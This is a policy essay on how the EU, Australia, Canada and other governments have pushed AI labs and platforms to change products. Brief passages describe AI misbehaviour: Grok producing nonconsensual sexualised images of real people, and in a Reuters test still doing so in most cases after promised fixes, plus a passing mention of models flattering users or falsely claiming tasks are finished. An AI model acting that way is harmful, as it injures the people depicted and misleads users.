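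These frameworks describe how the lab tests a model and what it does about the risks it finds. Since one pretrained model normally serves the whole world, the results of tests run for European purposes also apply to the model people use in Wellington or Toronto. The lab could still restrict any filter it then adds to certain countries.

EU rules may well have led Anthropic to add a risk to its framework. In December 2025, Anthropic described a framework covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's published list also included harmful manipulation, one of the risks the EU requires providers of advanced models to address. The list gives no reason for the addition, but the EU requirement is the most likely one. If so, European rules led an American lab to assess a further risk in models that it sells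 everywhere. Finding out whether the models became less manipulative as a result would require comparing models from before and after the change.

Labelling is closer to a change in the product itself. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described two ways of marking AI-made images, by attaching information about their origin and by embedding a hidden watermark. The company was extending this work to audio, and it linked a further expansion, covering text and other kinds of output, to its commitments under a second EU code, on AI-generated content. OpenAI had been developing such marks for years, so the EU is responsible for at most part of the expansion. The marks could still spread beyond Europe, because images and recordings cross borders, and marking only files made in Europe would be of limited use even to Europeans.

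Only some of the documents are public. Anyone can read a published summary of training data, but OpenAI's public framework is only a summary of its full safety and security framework, and answers to the AI Office's information requests go to the AI Office. The Australian or Singaporean government needs its own legal power, or a good relationship with the EU, to see the rest.

### The case against an AI Brussels effect

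Some people doubted early on that the EU would shape AI as it had shaped data protection. In 2022, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* cited a warning that Europe might lose its advantage as other countries developed their own expertise in digital regulation. In November 2025, *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* concluded that the effect was less apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes an alternative in which the Act is one of several approaches and countries learn from each other's experiments.

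Other countries have imitated the EU's AI Act unevenly. The United States, home to most of the frontier labs, has no general federal law on AI. By comparison, Siegmann and Anderljung counted six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, that had adopted rules similar to the GDPR within about four years of its taking effect. Privacy Laws & Business lists Chile as having imitated the AI Act. Musthafa and Arundhati (2025) add that some countries have adopted parts of the Act and that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has used elements of it in policy documents. This is real influence, but policy documents place no obligations on labs.

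Companies have also learned to limit the reach of EU rules. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies responded to earlier digital laws by going to court, while others redesigned only their European services. AI labs have withheld some features from the EU. The EU itself has postponed the duties that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread beyond its borders. The delay may do more damage than its length suggests, because it gives companies reason to hope that other deadlines will move too.

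The article nonetheless predicts that the Act will have effects outside the EU, because it applies to foreign companies, fines for the worst breaches reach 7% of worldwide turnover, and running separate AI governance systems for each market would be complicated and legally risky. This argument is convincing for governance, and the labs' combined compliance documents are consistent with it. It is much less convincing for chatbot behaviour, because a filter or a system instruction can easily confine a change to Europe. Something similar happened under the GDPR, when companies changed their policies for nearly everyone but gave the new rights to fewer people.

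### The same conditions in a country with 1% or 2% of use

A country that supplies 1.6% of a lab's traffic has roughly a tenth of the weight that Siegmann and Anderljung gave the EU. Bradford's market-size condition compares a market's value with the cost of adapting to it, so such a country can still meet the condition when its demand costs little to satisfy, but not when compliance has a high one-off cost. The EU can make a lab pay that cost, and the lab may then extend the change to other markets because maintaining two products is inconvenient. In the Australian illustration above, the lab would pay at most $350 million a year to stay in the market.

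Regulatory capacity may be less of an obstacle than it appears. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began. A rich country could afford a team that size, although it would compete with the labs for people who know how to test frontier models.

A small country can easily pass strict rules but would find them hard to use. If Australia copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion, based on turnover of about $68 billion a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly twice the $1.1 billion used earlier to illustrate its yearly Australian revenue. A 3% fine exceeds a year's revenue from any country that supplies less than 3% of a lab's turnover. A lab might pay it once to protect many years of future sales,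 but it would leave if it expected to pay often. Smaller fines that the regulator actually imposed would probably achieve more.

Rules about what residents see easily meet the condition of inelastic targets, because the residents stay where they are. But training happens elsewhere, so although a small country can forbid the sale of a model trained in a certain way, it has no direct authority over the training.

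Non-divisibility depends mainly on what the country asks for, so it is the condition a small government can most influence through its choice of demands. Four kinds of demand are more likely to succeed than others.

The simplest case is when a jurisdiction requires an easy correction that nearly every user would accept. If a regulator shows that a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the lab would be embarrassed to keep giving that advice to everyone else.

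Other demands are hard to confine to one country. A safety report that a lab publishes for New Zealanders is available to Brazilians the same day. Marks on AI-made images travel with the images. But such demands also have to be cheap for labs to meet, which rules out most changes to the pretraining data.

A small country can also ask for something that the EU has already made the lab build. Since the lab has paid the one-off cost, extending the service to a few million more people may cost very little, as with the tools for downloading personal data. The change reaches only the country that asks, but it gives the lab one less reason to maintain the version without it. This approach works best if the country's rule is compatible with the European one. Siegmann and Anderljung note that conflicting national rules undermine the spread of a single product. A lab that faces such rules has to split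 its product or ignore one of them.

Finally, a country can write a law for other legislatures to copy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the AI Act was most likely to be copied by countries that are smaller than the United States and China and have no large AI companies to oppose it. Those countries could as easily copy a short, tested law from a small country with similar problems. Governments elsewhere have already taken up Australia's minimum age for social media. The size of the first country's market matters little, because each country that copies the law adds its own market.

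A lab has more reason to resist a law designed for other countries to copy, because complying in one country would encourage others to demand the same. Unless the drafters ask only for something the lab could accept doing everywhere, they will probably have to find the first few countries willing to copy the law before the lab decides whether to comply.

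## Platform laws in Australia and Canada, and how companies answered them

Australia and Canada passed laws to make Google and Meta pay news publishers. The laws worked in similar ways, but Meta blocked news for six days in Australia and for years in Canada. In both countries, Google threatened to remove services but eventually paid.

### Australia's News Media Bargaining Code

Australia's news media bargaining code, which became law in early 2021, lets the Treasurer designate a platform that has far more bargaining power than the country's news businesses. A designated platform must negotiate with registered news businesses over payment. If they can't agree, each side gives an arbitration panel one final offer, and the panel chooses between them. This discourages extreme offers, because the panel would probably pick the other side's. A platform that refuses to take part risks a fine of up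 to 10% of its Australian turnover.

In January 2021, Google told a Senate committee that it would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine from Australia if the draft became law. Within a month, it was signing deals with large publishers instead. Facebook carried out its own threat on February 18, when it stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. It also took down the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services.

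Money9 reported that Facebook agreed six days later to lift the ban in return for amendments, and then signed deals with three publishers. The amendments required the Treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it and to give it a month's notice, and they added a period of mediation before arbitration. A company could now avoid designation by paying enough publishers voluntarily, so the threat of arbitration led to deals without any arbitration.

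The terms of the deals were confidential, but State of Digital Publishing puts their total value at A$200 million to A$250 million a year. Meta, Facebook's owner, paid about A$70 million of that, according to Capital Brief, and announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. Google kept renewing at least some of its deals, and lists 2024 extensions covering more than 80 rural and regional publications.

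The Treasurer could have responded by designating Meta. But the code applied only to platforms that carried news, and by 2024 Meta had shown in Canada that it was willing to stop carrying news.

### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. Like Australia's law, the Act used final-offer arbitration, but no minister had to designate the platforms it covered. It applied to any platform that carried news and was large enough to have a strong bargaining advantage over publishers. A platform could get an exemption by signing deals that met the Act's criteria and satisfied the broadcasting regulator.

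Meta started removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on August 1, 2023, months before the Act took effect. It kept the block in place during that summer's wildfire evacuations, despite appeals from the government, and during the federal election of April 2025.

Google also said it would remove Canadian news links, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google C$172 million a year and Meta C$62 million. The agreement also allowed Google to pay a single organisation, which divides the money among publishers, so Google avoided negotiations with hundreds of newsrooms and the risk that arbitrators would set a higher price.

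The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that Canadian news outlets' engagement on Facebook and Instagram (likes, comments and shares) fell by 85% in the first year of Meta's block. The outlets made up little of this on other platforms, and their total social media engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting. These figures don't measure how much readership or income the outlets lost. Local newsrooms probably suffered most, since many had relied on Facebook to reach readers who never visited their websites.

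Meta seems to have lost very little. Similarweb figures published by Reuters in August 2023 showed that Canadians were using Facebook about as much as before the block. A year into it, only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, according to the Observatory. People kept discussing politics on Facebook and shared screenshots of articles they could no longer link to.

### Why Meta left and Google paid

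In the formula above, a company compares the cost of complying with the cost of leaving the market. Under the news laws, platforms could instead drop news and keep the rest of their business in the country, which was cheaper than leaving. They would therefore pay no more than news was worth to them, which could be far less than the value of the whole market.

Paying C$62 million a year to keep carrying news made little commercial sense for Meta. The company said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and Canadian usage figures suggest that few people left when it disappeared. News matters more to Google because people use search engines to find out what has just happened, and a search engine that leaves out the country's newspapers works badly for that.

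Meta signed deals with publishers in Australia in 2021 but refused to in Canada two years later, partly because the laws were designed differently. In Australia, Meta could choose its publishers, negotiate in private and avoid designation. In Canada, the amount it might have to pay was more open-ended. Meta had also become less interested in news by then, and it didn't renew its Australian deals when they expired.

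Paying Canada had probably also become a riskier precedent for Meta. By the summer of 2023, legislators in California and New Zealand were working on similar laws. Payment would have strengthened the case for those laws, while blocking news in Canada showed other governments that Meta might do the same to them. Google faced the same risk, but it got a fixed price well below the government's estimate.

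### Australia closes the way out

Australia's government announced a new scheme, the News Bargaining Incentive, in December 2024, and Parliament passed it on August 20, 2026. According to the Australian Taxation Office, it took effect on August 27 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. It charges large search and social media services 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue. They owe the charge whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*), so Meta can no longer avoid paying by removing news.

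Companies also cannot easily avoid the charge by moving business abroad. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) explains that it covers advertising aimed at Australian users even when the advertiser and the platform are both outside Australia.

The government would prefer the companies to sign deals with publishers. A platform can reduce its charge by 150% of what it pays large news businesses and by 200% of what it pays small and medium-sized ones. To qualify, it must sign new deals with at least eight news groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

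A platform that earns A$4 billion a year from Australian advertising would owe A$110 million. If it instead paid eight large publishers about A$9.2 million each, or A$73 million in total, the charge would fall to zero. Eight deals with small publishers would also eliminate the charge, at a total cost of A$55 million. A company that intends to stay in Australia therefore has a good financial reason to negotiate, even if it has no use for the articles.

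| | Australia, 2021 | Canada, 2023 | Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Platforms the Treasurer designates | Large platforms that carry news | Large search and social media services, with or without news |
| Ways to avoid the obligation | Sign private deals or drop news | Sign deals that earn an exemption or drop news | Sign deals with at least eight news groups or leave the market |
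| Meta's response | Six-day block, then deals until 2024 | Long-term block | Opposed the law and held off on deals until the terms were final |
| Google's response | Deals, many of them renewed | C$100 million a year | Must make new deals or pay |

Capital Brief reported that before the law passed, Meta was rejecting approaches from Australian publishers and would not consider deals until the government had settled the details. Meanwhile, Meta was paying News Corp for American and British content for its AI products, according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). The contract did not include News Corp's Australian articles, although the company is one of Australia's biggest publishers. Meta may have had less use for them. It also had a reason to wait, because a deal signed early might not have counted towards the charge.

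It is too soon to say how much the new law will raise, or in what form. The Centre for Media Transition at UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, expected the first year might bring in a lot of money, because some platforms had few deals to count against the charge. After that, the platforms could sign enough deals to leave the fund for newsrooms empty, pay the whole charge, or do some of each. SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms* (2026) reported that deals must be complete by the end of a platform's reporting period. Google and Meta end their financial years on December 31, so they probably have until then to reduce their charges for 2026.

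### The minimum age for social media

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Courts can fine a company up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face no penalty. The law initially covered ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and X.

None of the ten platforms left Australia. They closed accounts and checked ages, in some cases by estimating a user's age from a selfie. Reddit challenged the law in court but complied while it waited for a decision. In January 2026, the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta had closed nearly 550,000 of these.

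The figure is good evidence that the platforms acted on the law, but much weaker evidence that children stopped using social media. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the figure must include many second accounts and abandoned ones. It also doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age, used a parent's account or watched videos without logging in.

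The companies made these changes only in Australia and let 14-year-olds elsewhere keep their accounts. In the formula's terms, a worldwide change would have been very expensive because the platforms would have lost their young users everywhere. They could afford a local version because they already knew roughly where their users were.

Other governments soon took up the idea. In November 2025, Malaysia announced a minimum age of 16 and Denmark announced one of 15. France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister proposed 16 the following month. These steps were not yet laws. Australia had given these governments a working example within weeks, though they also had their own reasons for worrying about children online. Australia's law changed the platforms' behaviour only in Australia, and it influenced other countries mainly through their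 legislatures, which is a de jure effect.

Meta responded to the news laws by removing news from Facebook, which defeated the purpose of Canada's law because Canada wanted news to stay there. The same tactic would not have worked against Australia's law to keep children off social media, since a platform that shut children out was doing what the law required.

### Google's warning about Gmail

A company can also oppose a rule by warning that compliance would require changes voters dislike. In November 2026, Google told a Senate hearing that age checks in Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill could force it to block under-18s from Gmail (Stan, 2026, *Google warns Australian safety bill could block teens from Gmail*). It also argued that the bill might require "intrusive monitoring" of emails and files (Information Age, 2026, *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'*).

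Borbon (2026) reported in *Australia new bill puts teens' Gmail access at risk, Google warns* that the bill had already passed the House of Representatives and needed cross-party support in the Senate. Google therefore gave its warning while a few senators could still get the bill amended, much as it had with its 2021 warning about its search engine.

This threat is more believable than the earlier one to withdraw search, although Google's failure to carry that one out is a reason to doubt it. Withdrawing search would have meant giving up one of Google's most profitable products in Australia, whereas teenagers' email accounts probably earn it very little. Most of the loss would come later, if people who had started with another email service at 15 never switched to Gmail. The Senate could remove the reason for the threat by exempting email or changing the age checks.

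### Pressure from Washington

Canada and Australia also have to consider how the United States, where most of these companies are based, will respond. In 2024, Canada introduced a 3% digital services tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later, Canada's government announced that it would drop the tax.

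The talks resumed, but Trump ended them again in October over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario. Canada had given up a tax it expected to raise billions of dollars, and the negotiations it got in return lasted less than four months.

Australia has faced similar pressure over its news charge. American technology companies have sought help against the plan since at least March 2025, when their trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained to the US trade agency, Capital Brief reported. *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026) reports that the Trump administration called Australia's approach "foreign extortion" in April 2026. *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, Meta accused Australia of breaching its free trade agreement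 with the United States and pointed to US action against others.

Later that month, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that introduced a digital services tax, according to Sydney Sun's *Trump warns EU over digital services taxes*. It is debatable whether Australia's charge counts as one. Gao wrote earlier that it looked very much like such a tax, and has since noted that the law does not single out any country's companies. CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) argues that the charge mainly burdens American firms and breaks the trade agreement by rewarding them for buying Australian news.

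Australia passed the law anyway. Before that, the government raised the rate from 2.25% to 2.5% and then 2.75%. It also narrowed the charge from all Australian revenue to advertising revenue, which met one of Meta's objections. The government said the original version would have discouraged technology companies from expanding there. UTS thinks trade concerns had at least some influence on the final design, particularly the decision to keep a link to the old bargaining code.

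The day after the vote, Australia's Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said the charge "would stack up" against an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*). The following week, the industry group NetChoice called on the Trump administration to open such an investigation.

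Canada had much more to lose than Australia because it sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, compared with roughly a twentieth for Australia. The threat to Canada was also immediate, because the talks had already stopped and the first payments were due within days. How well a small country can resist this kind of pressure probably depends more on its trade with the United States than on how many of its people use a particular platform.

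A government still faces this pressure if it regulates products instead of taxing companies. Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill would require social media platforms to keep prompting users to switch off feeds ranked by an algorithm, with fines of up to A$109 million. In September, a White House spokesperson responded by warning against "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion" (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). The communications minister, Anika Wells, rejected that description, and the House of Representatives passed the bill within two months. But rules on how a chatbot behaves could draw the same response, since they would also mean fines for American companies.

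Even an unsuccessful threat can weaken a law if it makes companies doubt that the government will enforce it. In the earlier example of an Australian election rule, a lab complied at a cost of $28 million a year because it expected to lose $60 million by refusing. If American pressure cut the chance of enforcement by two thirds, the expected loss would fall to $20 million and the lab would refuse.

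### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs can remove some chatbot features as easily as Facebook removed news. A lab can turn off image editing or voice conversations in one country and continue to sell everything else there. Removing the feature solves the problem when a government wants it to stop, as with nude images of real people. But a lab can also drop a feature that the government wants it to keep and improve, as Meta did with news in Canada. A law requiring chatbots to give better medical advice, for example, might lead a lab to block medical questions in that country.

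Other behaviour comes from training and affects almost every answer, such as a tendency to flatter users or to claim that a task is finished when it isn't. A lab can't switch off flattery just in Canada, but it could write a system instruction against it there, which is easy but may not work well, or train and test a separate version. If neither satisfies the regulator, the lab has to change the model for everyone, refuse, or leave the market. A lab would lose much more by leaving than Meta lost by dropping news, which gives the government more leverage, but changing the model may also cost more than anything the news laws required.

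Labs also differ from Facebook in how they make money. Facebook's users pay nothing, and after it blocked news in Canada, advertisers could still reach about as many Canadians as before. A lab that stopped serving Canada would immediately lose subscriptions and business contracts. Its customers would also notice, whereas many Canadians never realised that news had gone from Facebook. A company that had built its software on the model would have good reason to complain to the lab and to its own government.

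A lab also usually knows from billing which country a paying customer is in, so it can confine a change to one country more easily for subscribers than for people who use a free chatbot without an account.

Australia's new charge suggests a way to prevent partial withdrawal. A government could charge a lab a percentage of all its local revenue unless it met certain safety conditions, so that turning off one feature would not reduce the bill. According to the law firm JWS (2026), the news charge itself excludes search services that run mainly on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, but covers search engines that only use them to summarise results. RMIT's *News Bargaining Incentive overhaul delivers wins for smaller publishers* calls this exclusion an AI gap.

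At the same rate of 2.75%, a charge on the $1.1 billion used earlier to illustrate Anthropic's yearly Australian revenue would be about $30 million. That is slightly more than the $28 million cost of complying in the election example, so the lab would have only a weak reason to comply and might pay instead. Payment would be an acceptable result for the news charge, because the government passes the money on to newsrooms. But if a lab paid a safety charge without changing its model, users would be no safer, so the government would have to set the charge well above the cost of making the change.

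## Local versions, delayed launches and withdrawals by AI labs

AI labs have responded to national demands in much the same ways as Meta and Google responded to the news laws. They have changed a product worldwide, offered a different version in one country, launched late or not launched at all. All but the first require the lab to treat people in one country differently, and users can often get round the difference.

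### How a lab treats one country differently

A lab first has to work out where a user is. The device's internet address usually shows the country, and the lab can also check the country of the phone number, payment card or app store account. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the device's address by sending traffic through another country, but it doesn't change the country of the payment card.

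The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks in Italy after ChatGPT became unavailable there in 2023. They also found that the output of programmers in Italy, compared with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

Location checks also don't cover other routes to the same model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and stayed available in Italy throughout. A lab may see only the address of a business customer's server, which can be in a different country from the people typing the questions.

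Once the lab knows the country, it can add a system instruction, run a filter or switch to a separately trained version. Each has its own way of failing:

- A model can apply an instruction too broadly. If the instruction is to avoid discussing candidates, the model may also refuse to explain how to register to vote.
- A filter built mainly on English examples may miss the same request in Malay or in teenage slang.
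- A fine-tuned version, meaning one with extra post-training for the country, goes out of date. The lab has to repeat the work and the testing whenever it replaces the underlying model, so the country may have to wait for each new release.

None of these tools works for a model that people can download, because the lab doesn't see the conversations. The lab can only state in the licence who may use the model. Large companies will probably follow the licence, but anyone else can still copy the files.

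### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT there and that its CEO, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

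OpenAI wrote to the regulator on April 6 and 7, offering to cooperate and asking it to lift the ban, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) then set out the conditions, most of them due by April 30. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after OpenAI withdrew it, as Chan (2023) reported. The table compares the main conditions with what OpenAI had done by April 28.

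| Condition | OpenAI's response | Who got the change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how ChatGPT uses personal data | New privacy policy and notice, linked from a "welcome back" page | Page shown in Italy |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | Opt-out form | Europe |
| Correct false statements about people, or erase them if correction is impossible | Erasure only | Europe at least |
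| Ask users their age | Users confirm that they are over 13 and, if minors, have a parent's consent | Italy |
| Verify users' ages by September 30 | Still to do | – |
| Run a publicity campaign by May 15 | Still to do | – |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describe most of these changes. The age question was milder than the version in the regulator's conditions, which would have required users to declare that they were over 18.

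On April 25, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI also gave all users a switch that turned off their chat history and kept those conversations out of training. OpenAI presented it as easier than its existing opt-out process, so the company may have been planning it already, but the timing suggests that Italy at least sped it up. According to VelvetMag (2023), OpenAI said that some of its measures also covered people outside Europe.

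Nearly all the conditions concerned OpenAI's handling of data, and only the one about false statements concerned the model's output. The Next Web (2023) reported that OpenAI told the regulator it was "technically impossible" to correct such statements. The regulator had allowed for this by accepting erasure instead. Italy got much of what it asked for within a month, but it got the least on its request for a change in the model.

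In November 2024, the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included training on personal data without a proven legal basis and failing to run the publicity campaign. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the decision because the regulator no longer had the authority to make it.

Under the EU's data protection law, a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment on February 15, 2024, three weeks after Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court ruled that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

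The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to legal scholars cited by PPC Land. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the outcome a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. When the court ruled, no other European regulator had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

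Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT worked because OpenAI lost its Italian users until it satisfied the regulator. The fine came 19 months after the ban, when OpenAI had already regained access to those users. Australia, Singapore and Canada are outside the EU's data protection system, so a lab could not move a case out of their jurisdiction by opening an office in Dublin.

### One company, two regulators

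The Garante issued a similar order in January 2025 against the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose chatbot had gained millions of downloads in a few days. According to Garante Privacy (2026), the order restricted the two companies behind the service from processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. More than a year later, Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force.

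DeepSeek responded differently in South Korea, which has almost as many people as Italy. The country's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads in February 2025. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to Korean app stores in late April.

### Grok and the sexualised images

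In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed later that week. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. It also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images were illegal. xAI therefore answered one scandal with both a worldwide change and a local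 one.

The Philippines restored access within a week of its block, Malaysia on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1. All three acted on assurances from the company.

Reuters tested whether the restrictions worked. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January, after the company said its changes had stopped such edits, Grok complied with 29 of 43 (67%). Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such pictures, but the chatbot still made them in private.

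These tests did not cover Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, so Grok may have refused more often there, but they do show how far the worldwide change fell short. A government that lifts a block in return for a promise would do better to run a similar test first, which a few people can do in an afternoon.

We can't credit the three countries with the change xAI did make. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, California's attorney general opened another on January 14, and the European Commission had already ordered X to keep its records about Grok.

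### Companion apps in Australia

Australia has also set rules for AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that require these services to keep sexual conversations and material encouraging suicide or self-harm away from children. The services had until March 9, 2026 to comply and face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

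Shortly before the deadline, Reuters reviewed 50 AI chat services and found that some had added or announced age checks, some planned to block Australian users, and most had taken no visible step. Many of the companies behind these services are small and have no staff or assets in Australia, so they may doubt that eSafety could collect a fine.

In November 2025, eSafety announced that a company behind several widely used "nudify" websites had blocked Australians from using them after an official warning. About 100,000 Australians a month had been visiting the sites. eSafety wanted to protect Australian children from these services, and the withdrawal mostly achieved that.

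Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, went further than Australia required and stopped under-18s everywhere from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it announced in October 2025. American families had sued the company over teenagers' deaths, and the US Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry the month before. These are more likely reasons for the change than the legal notice that Australia's eSafety regulator had sent the company days before the announcement.

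### Late launches

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU and Canada. It planned to launch in the EU in June. Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about Bard's effects on privacy, and Google postponed the launch until July 13. By then it had added explanations and privacy controls, and it agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

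Google did not launch its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) in Canada until February 2024, though no Canadian regulator had publicly told it to hold back. Canada's privacy commissioner was investigating ChatGPT at the time, and Google had been in a dispute with the government over the Online News Act, which they settled about ten weeks before the launch. Either might explain the delay.

Claude also reached the EU before Canada. Anthropic expanded it to 95 countries in October 2023, to the EU in May 2024 and to Canada a few weeks later. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a lab unsure about the law in several places may deal with the largest market first.

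A small country can also share a delay that its neighbours caused. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024 everywhere it offered ChatGPT except the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, which got access at the end of February 2025. Switzerland is outside the EU and makes its own privacy law, but OpenAI treated it as part of the same region.

### Models and services that labs withheld

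In June 2024, Meta agreed with the Irish regulator to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. The next month, it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

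The licence made a large exception for people in the EU, who could use a product containing the model if a company from elsewhere had built it. A Norwegian or American firm could therefore sell Germans an app that a German firm could not legally make. Meta kept the model from EU developers, who had reason to complain to their own governments, while ordinary users lost much less.

Meta ended its pause on training in May 2025, after the regulator had obtained clearer notices, a better way to object, and measures to remove identities from the data and filter the model's output, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Meta therefore adapted one product and withheld another in the same market over the same period. It needed European posts to train its models, but it had little direct revenue to lose by withholding the Llama models, which it gave away.

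AI labs restricted access in Hong Kong even though it had not asked them to change their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all left it out when they first launched their chatbots. In July 2024, OpenAI also began blocking software connections from places it did not support, although customers in Hong Kong could still reach its models through Microsoft's cloud. Hong Kong is rich and has 7.5 million people, many of them in finance and other office work, so it would probably have been a small high-usage market, but its position as part of China mattered more.

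Anthropic later extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Leaving Australia would cost about as much in the illustration above, and Anthropic was much smaller in 2025. Labs will evidently give up a market of this size when they think the reason is good enough.

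### What OpenAI will change for a government

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for national partnerships, with a first goal of ten projects with countries or regions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the deals would not follow a single template, but it was still unclear how far the company would customise ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

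OpenAI answered part of that question in February 2026. Its limits come in two sets, and a government's options depend on which set applies.

The first set, the red lines, applies to every deployment, including versions made for governments. Besides persecution and mass surveillance, OpenAI rules out using its models for weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation or eroding people's participation in civic life. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec did not change these red lines.

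The second set applies only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. For these, OpenAI promises to keep the balance of facts, to label anything it leaves out for legal reasons and to identify anything it adds to an answer. A law could therefore probably require ChatGPT to show a crisis line or an official health warning, but users would know that the text had been added. OpenAI also promises not to use system messages to make its own products less objective.

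The exception for legal compliance is broad because OpenAI does not state any standard that a law must meet before ChatGPT follows it. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell someone asking about gay rights that the request violates the law. A democracy that wants a safety rule and an autocracy that wants censorship would both use this exception. Each time OpenAI grants a government's request, it will find it harder to tell the next government that such a change can't be made.

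The version for the Emirati government tests the first set of limits. If it follows the monarchy's political line, as the UAE reportedly hoped, OpenAI will have to decide when expressing a political outlook becomes manipulation, which its public documents don't settle. The promise of objectivity covers citizens who think they are using the ordinary ChatGPT, but not officials who know their government commissioned the tool.

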